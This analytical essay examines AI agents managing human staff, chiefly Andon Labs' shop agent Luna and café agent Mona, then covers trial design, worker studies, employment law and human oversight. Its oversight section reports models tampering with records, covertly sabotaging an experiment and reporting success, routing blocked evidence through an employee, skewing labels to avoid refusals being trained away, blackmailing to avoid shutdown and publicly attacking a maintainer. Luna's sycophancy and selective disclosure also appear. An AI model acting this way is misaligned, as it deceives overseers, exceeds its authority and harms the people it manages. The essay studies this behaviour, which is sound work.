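Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless someone asked, although this is as relevant to a person deciding whether to take a job as the hours. When Felix Johnson, one of the first employees, asked in his interview whether he would ever speak to a human, Luna told him no. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, it replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" But SFist says that Luna failed to tell the two people it hired that an AI would be their only boss. The Next Web quotes its explanation that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it might put off good candidates. Luna therefore seems to have answered truthfully when asked, but to have considered it acceptable to say nothing otherwise because this helped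 it recruit.

Luna also set pay. The business magazine SUCCESS reports that Luna offered women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. This can't show whether Luna favours men, because there were only two or three employees and the man may have had more experience. The lab could test this by rerunning the pay decision many times with the same application, changing only the name. Either way, an employer would want a reason on record before paying people differently for the same work.

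SUCCESS reports that Luna saw an employee checking a phone during a slow hour in security footage, and responded by changing the staff handbook, which applied to everyone. This raises a privacy concern, because a camera installed to prevent theft was also used to supervise employees.

Luna was very lenient with requests from staff. It granted days off even when that meant closing the shop, offered to lend an employee money, and approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California's labour rules. According to a summary of an article from The Decoder on the Japanese site TechFeed, Luna and the café's agent between them approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals.

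The 26 approvals are weaker evidence than they seem that Luna approved requests too readily, because a sensible manager who grants 95% of requests would grant 26 in a row about a quarter of the time. Approving the requests that closed the shop is better evidence, because the downside was obvious and Luna could have offered another day.

Staff seem to have liked working there. The part-time employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called the boss "a damn near non-entity". Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports that employees were content, despite the losses. The part-time employee's description suggests that the job was enjoyable more because nobody was really in charge than because Luna treated staff well. It also suggests that staff were deciding much of the daily work for themselves.

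### The café in Stockholm

The café's agent, Mona, started with a lease and a little over $21,000. Fortune reports that when Mona needed a barista, it posted the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, all on its own. The Hustle says Mona mostly coped with European regulations and staffing.

Mona's purchasing was much worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were going off too quickly. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". The newsletter betteconnects adds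 that Mona bought four first-aid kits and sent staff messages outside working hours, which is less acceptable in Sweden than in the United States.

The egg mistakes show what human staff contribute under an AI manager. The baristas worked every day in a kitchen that Mona had never seen in use. They stopped the second mistake because they knew how the oven worked and were willing to contradict their boss, but they could not stop the first because Mona placed the order without asking them. A new human manager would probably make the first mistake less often, because they could walk through the kitchen. An agent could make up for much of this disadvantage by asking the staff before it orders anything new.

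By mid-May the café had spent most of its money and taken in about $5,700 in sales, according to Associated Press figures cited by The Hustle. The lab later published a post called "Why Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview Lost Money Running Andon Café", which is listed in the reading list *‘tech economics’ directory*. Going by the title, the café ran on a Google model, whereas Luna has run on Anthropic's. The two businesses also differ in country, trade and budget, so their results can't show which company's model manages better.

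### How an employee came to be dismissed

The lab announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026 in a post titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the lab called it the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human, but also said that it was a single event and that the lab had to remind Luna to act. Gig work platforms already suspended workers' accounts automatically, but this case was new because a general-purpose language model had hired the person, written the rules and then reasoned about the case in words.

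TechFeed gives the fullest account of what happened:

1. Six days before the employee was hired, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further ones dismissal.
2. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and on one shift alone opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The employee also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.
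3. Luna lost track of the handbook. The lab eventually told it to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was still a good fit.
4. Luna found the handbook and proposed only a warning.
5. A researcher pointed out that several formal conversations had already taken place, including a written warning.
6. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with a two-week plan for improvement.
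7. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder, has admitted that its question was a leading one, according to Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news site that summarises a report in Time. This makes it hard to say who decided on the dismissal. The lab chose the moment, raised the question of fit, rejected Luna's first answer and carried out its last. Luna assembled the case and chose dismissal over a milder option it had also proposed. On this occasion, Luna was closer to advising a manager than to being one.

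Luna's first answer was also more reasonable than it looks. The handbook required a formal warning before dismissal, so a warning was the correct next step for anyone who did not know that one had already been given, but Luna should have checked the record first. LobsterBlog says Luna proposed a formal warning, while TechFeed says it proposed only a verbal one.

The Next Web says that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, which seems to conflict with the lab's count of 27 late arrivals and no warnings. The count may cover an earlier period, or the warnings may have been about spending and instructions rather than lateness. The discrepancy matters because failing to follow through on warnings is a different fault from never giving them.

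The reports also disagree about which model Luna was running. SFist says it was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening in April. The lab's announcement, which NDTV reproduces, says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. The Next Web's report of the dismissal names Sonnet 4.6, probably because that was the model at launch. By a later incident in July, Luna was running Claude Fable 5. The late arrivals went on for months, so more than one model may have overlooked them.

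Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Most shop managers would surely have done something before the seventeenth late arrival. But the lateness can explain only a little of the shop's losses. If the shop took $500 over an eight-hour day, opening 68 minutes late would cost it about $71 in sales. Even if all 17 late arrivals had delayed the opening by that long, the shop would have lost about $1,200 in sales, while its bank balance fell by almost $39,000. The shop would still have lost money if Luna had been stricter, because the stock did not sell.

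### What other models did with the same cases

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal three times with each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models recommended it more consistently. When the lab later tested GPT-4o, an old model known for agreeing with users too readily, the model chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

Each model was run only three times. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time would do so in all three runs only about half the time, and a model that recommends it 50% of the time would have a one-in-eight chance of never doing so. The replays are good evidence that Luna's recommendation was not specific to Opus 4.8, but there are too few of them to show reliably how any two of the models differ.

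The replays also leave out what went wrong in the shop, which was the agent's failure to act without prompting. Each replay presumably included the lab's reminder and leading question, so the models only had to respond to a problem someone had already raised. To test whether a model would act by itself, the lab could start each replay on the day of the third late arrival, say nothing, and count the days until the model does something.

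The leading question also makes it unclear whether more capable models recommended dismissal more often because they weighed the facts better or because they were better at guessing what the lab wanted. Asking a question that favours the employee would help to separate these explanations. A model is following the questioner's lead if it recommends dismissal when asked whether the employee is "still a good fit", but a second chance when asked whether the employee "deserves more support".

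The lab also replayed a second case, the search for a replacement. The applicant had changed jobs often, which Luna took as a sign of broad experience. The models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays. When the lab reminded them how the dismissed employee had behaved, they decided to check references first in 18 of the 21. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. The models also recommended hiring in 17 of the 21 replays. The lab finally required at least one confirmed reference. None was confirmed, and the applicant did not get the job.

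This result is stronger than that of the dismissal replays because all the models made the same choice, and most kept to it after the reference check they had requested failed. A manager who asks for references and then hires without them has not really made the hire depend on them, though an unreachable reference does not prove that an applicant is bad, and a paid trial is a reasonable way to learn more.

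A tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it could explain most of what Luna did, including both its leniency and the dismissal. An employee who wanted Friday off got it, an applicant who wanted the job got an offer, and when the lab seemed to want a dismissal, Luna recommended one. The pattern fits this explanation, but no one has yet used a replay to test it directly.

### Memory, initiative and judgment

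Luna's mistakes fall into three kinds that call for different remedies. In a failure of memory, the agent no longer has a fact it needs. In a failure of initiative, it has the fact but does nothing until someone asks. In a failure of judgment, it has the facts and considers the question but chooses badly.

The lost rota and handbook were failures of memory. A better model may search its notes more reliably, but the surrounding software also matters because it controls which notes the model receives each day. A shop could give the agent the handbook and the week's rota every morning at little cost.

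It is harder to tell whether Luna also lacked initiative over the late arrivals. The lab told it to find the rules and asked for an assessment at about the same time, so nobody knows whether having the handbook back would have been enough to make Luna act. Luna recorded only six of 17 late arrivals, which suggests it would not have been, since Luna didn't need to remember the penalty to log them. Here too, a simple program could help by comparing opening times with the rota, counting late arrivals over 30 days, and prompting the agent for a decision when the count reaches three. The agent would then look much more decisive, but the initiative would come from whoever wrote the program.

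The July incident is the best evidence on whether a newer model solves the problem, though it is only one case. An employee told Luna, by then running Fable 5, to expect a half-hour delay, then sent no further word and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the matter as "no issue", News Anyway reports. The information needed to notice the extra hour was all in one recent exchange, so poor long-term memory does little to explain the failure. A kind reply to someone who is running late is good management, but recording a 91-minute delay as no issue is bad management because the next decision about that employee will rest on the record.

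The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models have better judgment. They seem more willing to make an unpleasant decision when someone presents the whole case and asks for one, but the hiring replays show no such improvement. Purchasing also involves judgment, and the lab has not published a comparison of how different models would have stocked the same shop. Vending-Bench compares models at buying and selling, but only in simulation.

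None of the three views of current AI predicted this pattern very well. The lab set the aim, as the human-direction view recommends, but Luna was worst at following up the work. The checkability view fits the trouble with hiring and stock, but lateness is easy to check, and Luna still let it pass. Its defenders could answer that developers train models on problems that are stated for them, and that nobody has trained them to notice, without being prompted, that an employee is late for the third time. Generalists can point out that Luna hired people, found tradespeople and opened a shop within its budget, which no agent could have done a few years earlier. They have more difficulty explaining the July incident, because a new employee who had just been through the dismissal would have been watching for lateness.

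### The comparison nobody has made

A human manager might have lost just as much money. The lease is expensive, a boutique selling candles and art books is a hard business, and many new shops lose money in their first months. Neither Andon Market nor Andon Café has a matching human-managed business to compare it with, so we can't tell how much of the losses came from having an AI manager.

The two businesses are also unusual in other ways. Press coverage brings in curious visitors an ordinary shop would not get. Guaranteed pay protects the staff from the agent's mistakes and may make them more patient with it. The lab steps in when it chooses and has changed the model behind Luna at least twice, so even a recovery at Andon Market would be hard to attribute to any one system.

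A fair trial would randomly assign many similar small teams, such as the branches of one chain, to an AI manager, a human manager or no manager. Teams without a manager would divide the manager's duties among themselves, with the same budget, written procedures and company card. The account of the boss as a near non-entity shows why this third group is needed. If shops did as well under an AI as under a person, the reason might be that experienced shop assistants need little managing, and only a comparison with the teams without a manager could rule that out.

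The number of teams depends on how much their results vary. Let *δ* be the smallest difference worth detecting and *σ* the standard deviation of results between teams, both as a share of average performance. For a comparison of two arms, each arm needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*² / *δ*²

teams. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that is not there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that is. With a difference of 10% and a spread of 25%, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 6.25, or 98 teams per arm and 294 in all.

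| Design | Teams in each arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 20% | 25 |
| Detect a difference of 10% | 98 |
| Detect a difference of 10%, with a stricter standard because there are three comparisons | 131 |
| Detect a difference of 10%, adjusting for each team's results in the previous year | 50 |
| Detect a difference of 5% | 392 |

The fourth design assumes a correlation of 0.7 between one year's results and the next. Last year's results then account for about half of the variation, so the trial needs only about half as many teams. This is a good reason to use established branches rather than new shops, which have no results from the previous year.

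By the same formula, a trial with one team in each arm and a spread of 25% could reliably detect only a difference of about 99%, roughly the difference between an average shop and one that achieves nothing. Andon Labs cannot make even that comparison because it has no human-managed shop.

If an AI manager costs less than a human one, it may be enough for an employer to show that the AI is no more than 10% worse. Showing this also takes about 98 teams per arm if the two are equally good.

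The trial's credibility would depend on several details. AI and human managers should be able to consult the same head office, which would log each request, each correction and the time it took. Otherwise, a heavily supervised agent could appear independent. Branches where the company removes a failing AI manager should still count as AI branches, because excluding them would make the AI managers look more successful than they were. The company should also use the same model throughout the trial, or announce in advance when it will upgrade.

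Besides profit, the trial should record whether branches open on time, how many employees leave, whether people doing the same work get the same pay, and what staff say when their manager can't read their answers. Luna would probably have done badly on opening on time and well on what staff said privately. The trial should last at least six months, because employees who resent a manager may take that long to find another job.

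If every team worked under each kind of manager in turn, habits formed under one manager would affect the results for the next. A team that had spent two months under a boss who said "no worries" to every late arrival would bring that habit to the next manager, who would be wrongly blamed for the lateness. This design would cost less, however, because each team could be compared with itself.

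## Whether an AI can hold authority over people

A shop manager needs more than a good plan. The staff have to follow the manager's instructions, the manager has to stay within the powers the owner has granted, and someone has to answer for decisions that go wrong. An AI can't direct people if they ignore it, however good its plans are. Even if they readily obey it, it may still be unfit to manage them, for example because it conceals what it has done. People often use evidence that an AI can't direct staff to argue that it shouldn't, and vice versa.

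### How people respond to an AI boss

Few experiments have put people to work under a language model. Almog, Lippman and Martin came close in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026). In November 2024, they had 208 people write captions for 20 pictures of daily life. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% of those with the same kind of grader, so nobody gained from having a lenient one.

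People with the AI grader wrote more in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds. For a given length, however, their captions were worse by 12% to 20% of a standard deviation, whether people or a language model marked them. They were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, judging mainly by how often they pasted in text. The tools don't explain the lower quality, because captions written with outside help tended to be better. An employer might accept slightly careless work to save money, because grading everything cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with graduate students.

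*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested pay and fairness, using automatic managers that were not language models. Its 382 workers played the building game Minecraft and tried to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated each worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

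Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed rules based on each player's progress paid 18 cents, but its workers rated their treatment as equally fair and showed no clear drop in motivation. A second AI manager, trained on other people's ratings of recorded games, paid 11 cents, and its workers found their treatment less fair and lost motivation.

The human managers' generosity makes the workers' tolerance less surprising. The human managers rated 46% of attempts as advanced, although only 31% of workers rated themselves advanced, while the rule-based manager rated 1% of attempts as advanced. There was no clear evidence that it rated workers below their own estimate more often than the human managers did. The workers also couldn't talk to one another, so they couldn't learn what others earned, whereas shop assistants compare their pay and would have months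 rather than 40 minutes to do it.

The experiment suggests that an AI can get people to accept its decisions, and Dong and colleagues treat this as a warning. Employees' anger helps stop employers from underpaying them, so an AI boss that provokes less anger makes underpayment easier. This argument against allowing such a manager relies on evidence that the manager would be effective.

Other studies keep the manager's behaviour the same and change only what people believe about its source. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review. Everyone read the same text, but those who believed an AI had written all of it felt worse about it and expected it to do less for their motivation and their relationship with their supervisor. A review that a manager had written and then polished with AI was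 received about as well as one written without AI. About a third of participants misidentified the source afterwards, which probably made the differences look smaller than they were.

Li and Bitterly (2025) had 400 American employees imagine delivering food for either an AI or a human manager, with identical pay and monitoring. The employees trusted the AI much less. In further studies with over 1,500 employees, the gap in trust was small for routine matters, such as an ordinary request for time off, and large when somebody was in distress. Li and Bitterly also surveyed 400 delivery workers in China who were managed by software, half of whom had human managers as well. Workers in that half trusted the joint arrangement more when they could see what the human managers did, such as publicly reversing a wrong penalty. Some of that trust may reflect better treatment, since those managers did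 get unfair penalties changed.

Findings conflict on how criticism from an AI affects employees. *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* reports that criticism from an AI lowered employees' confidence in their abilities more than criticism from a human leader did, and made them withdraw more from their work. It also cites earlier research in which criticism from an AI improved performance.

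People may judge a manager more by whether it rewards them than by whether it is human. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) put 556 people into teams of three to solve a picture puzzle. A human or AI manager then gave one member of each team a £0.50 award, supposedly for the best performance but actually at random. Participants had no strong preference between human and AI managers beforehand. Afterwards, winners rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair, while losers rated theirs less favourably, especially if it was an AI presented as female.

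In an earlier study of compliance, *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (2024), Xu, Zhao and Yu found that people followed moral advice less when it came from an AI supervisor, because they worried less about how it would judge them. They complied more if the AI seemed more human. Worrying less about an AI's judgment could also explain why workers took less care in Almog and colleagues' experiment and less offence in Dong and colleagues', though neither experiment tested this directly.

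People tend to dislike the idea of an AI boss when they only imagine one, but those who worked under automatic evaluation mostly kept working. However, their sessions lasted little more than an hour, and the AI judged finished work rather than giving orders. Luna's staff accepted its authority for months, perhaps because it required so little of them. This evidence doesn't show that people would refuse to work for an AI, but they might work less carefully and turn to someone else when they are in trouble.

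### Whether agents keep to their instructions

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what work it had done.

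The model had also improved by becoming less inclined to give up when a task got hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two changes may be connected, because an agent that keeps trying will reach the limits of its authority more often. Luna, by contrast, used too little of its authority over its staff. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the model could have done a manager's work.

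*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report on models from six companies in simulated workplaces, describes misconduct in more detail. The researchers deliberately searched for serious failures, then repeated most of the scenarios 20 times with each model to see how often the failures recurred.

In one scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up the company's records, including a line showing a $35,000 payment to the founder's own account. GPT-5.5 removed the line in one run, refused to send investors a misleading notice in another, and warned investors without telling the founder in a third. In a second scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another AI, secretly replaced the data with zeros so that the experiment did nothing, and reported success. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of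 the other 11 models in that scenario interfered covertly, and it did so once, but most of them sometimes stopped or changed the work without permission and told the team.

In the scenario most relevant to managing people, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found evidence that its company was publishing a misleading safety result, and the company's leaders told it to drop the matter. When the system blocked its email to outside reviewers, the agent gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee, kept reminding her of the stakes, and helped word a question that she posted where other companies' researchers would see it. It also warned her of the risk to her job and told her that she didn't have to act.

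An employer can limit an agent's tools by blocking its email or capping its company card. These limits are weaker when the agent has staff, because it can ask an employee to send the email or make the purchase. Another AI played the employee in this simulation, so the simulation shows what an agent may try, but not whether a real person would agree.

Lynch and colleagues also found that a model's ratings can depend on their consequences for the one being rated. They showed models cases in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. When the prompt said that a "non-compliant" label would help to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt reversed the consequences, it did so in 3.3%. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to sympathise with. An AI manager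 might similarly leave a worker's third late arrival out of the record if it had been told that a third brings a formal warning.

At least one agent has acted against a person outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer who maintains the charting software matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. An agent with power over the volunteer's pay could have done more harm.

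There has also been progress. In an earlier study, models threatened to blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against this. Clearer rules helped with the labels, and Opus 4.8 labelled 92.2% of cases correctly once the researchers defined exactly what counted as non-compliant. Several other Claude models often declined to give a label, which at least lets the employer know there is a disagreement. In most of the comparisons below, newer models also misbehaved less often than older ones from the same company. Each figure is the number of runs out of 20 in which the model misbehaved.

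| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.8 | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash → 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with company records | 8 → 1 | 17 → 13 | 13 → 0 |
| Changed or stopped work without permission | 13 → 5 | 5 → 7 | Not tested → 8 |
| Sent confidential information outside the company | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

The improvement on record tampering is large for two of the three companies. But a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still misbehave in up to about 16% of runs overall (95% confidence interval). The researchers also refined the scenarios mainly against particular models, so other models may look safer because the researchers searched less hard for their weaknesses. An employer could reasonably conclude that misconduct is becoming rarer and still want a way to detect it.

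### Who answers for an AI manager's decisions

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own the money it pays out, be a party to an employment contract or be sued for unpaid wages. A person or a company has to be the employer, which is why Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff. *AI is Here to Stay*, which explores scenarios for AI in leadership, concludes that people remain legally and ethically responsible even when an AI leads. It adds that whoever supervises an AI leader needs to understand in detail how it works.

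Keeping the employer responsible also matters because an AI makes it easier to get improper conduct without ordering it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to do tasks on which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell out what the machine should do. Similarly, an owner might tell an AI manager only to cut labour costs, and never ask whether it did so by denying staff their breaks. If the law blamed the software, the owner would profit from not asking.

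In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018. It generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Dismissal clearly has such an effect, while a routine change of shift may not. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

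EU law goes further for people who work through platforms such as delivery apps. Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account or end their contract. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It does not cover an ordinary café, so the baristas in Stockholm would rely on the general rule.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for the software itself. Since February 2025 it has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, which limits how an AI manager may use security cameras. It also classes as high-risk those systems that hire, dismiss, evaluate or assign tasks to workers based on their behaviour or traits, and requires human oversight of them. The duties for these systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to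 as late as December 2027.

California, where Luna works, regulates the results of employment decisions more than who makes them. Since October 2025, state civil rights rules have made clear that employers may not use automated systems that discriminate against applicants or employees on grounds such as sex or race, and must keep related records for four years. An employer could face a claim if an AI manager paid women less for the same work, even if nobody had told it to. The rules do not require a human to make the decision, and in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people.

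These laws limit what employers may let an AI decide, but they are not evidence of how well it would decide. A legislature may pass such a law only so that a dismissed employee can ask a person for reasons. Likewise, California's lack of a ban does not mean that Luna was fit to manage anyone.

### Keeping people in command

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, making a general case for human command over AI. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company's overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control, and that it cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as a reason for urgency.

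Microsoft's draft code requires its models to accept any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down and to stay within their authorised scope, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The models may not expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model must fail a task if it can finish it only by breaking a rule. Microsoft accepts that this makes its models less capable in some ways. When it published the draft, it had not trained any model on the code and planned to use a revised version from 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether the code changes how models behave.

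These rules would address much of the misconduct that Lynch and colleagues found. A model that followed them would refuse to run an experiment it objected to rather than sabotage it in secret. But the rules limit a model's authority over people less than the phrase "human control" suggests. None of the reported provisions stops an operator (the business that deploys the model) from authorising it to assign shifts. The code takes precedence, followed by the operator's policies and then the user's instructions. An employee who works under such a model would probably count as a user. The employer could stop the model at any time, but the employee could be as much under its direction as Luna's staff are.

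Critics of human command as a safeguard reply that the human may be in charge in name only. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) studied people in healthcare, finance and management who use AI systems daily. In finance, software approved or refused loans and staff passed its decisions on to customers. In management, a system's recommendations on scheduling or hiring often became the expected course of action. Workplace habits and colleagues' expectations gave these systems much of a manager's influence, although no one had appointed them as managers. Only employees who depart from a recommendation have to justify their choice.

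European courts have faced the same problem. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. California's privacy regulator has tried to define real human involvement in rules that larger businesses must follow from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

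Regular contact with an agent does not guarantee such understanding. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a person and an agent can seem to agree about a situation while the person is losing control of it. The agent revises its plan as it works, gives fluent reasons that may have little basis, and may behave differently after an update. Their argument is theoretical rather than experimental, but Luna's employees have already worked under several models with the same name, and what they learned about one may not have held for the next.

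Some evidence suggests that human checks help. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared an AI system for economic research that needed human approval at set stages with a version that used the same language model without approvals. It reports that the human checks made the research reliable. However, it did not measure how long reviewers spent or what they paid attention to, so it can't show how little effort would have been enough.

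Supervising AI can also harm the people who do it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba in which staff supervised AI agents' chats with customers. Having staff only supervise may improve service in those chats, but it may also exhaust them emotionally and erode their skills. Staff who also served other customers themselves had more varied work, but when they stepped in too late with a customer who was already upset, the customer gave a lower rating.

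A reviewer with limited time should therefore study the decisions where review does the most good. Suppose an AI manager makes 200 decisions about staff in a week, and ten of them are bad. A reviewer has time to study 20 properly and catches 80% of the bad decisions among them. If the reviewer picks the 20 at random, the sample will contain one bad decision on average, and about nine of the ten will take effect. Suppose also that exactly 20 of the 200 decisions concern pay, discipline or dismissal, and that four of these are bad. A reviewer who studied those 20 would catch about three of the four in the same time. Clicking "approve" on the other 180 without studying them would protect nobody and would leave a record that a person had agreed to them.
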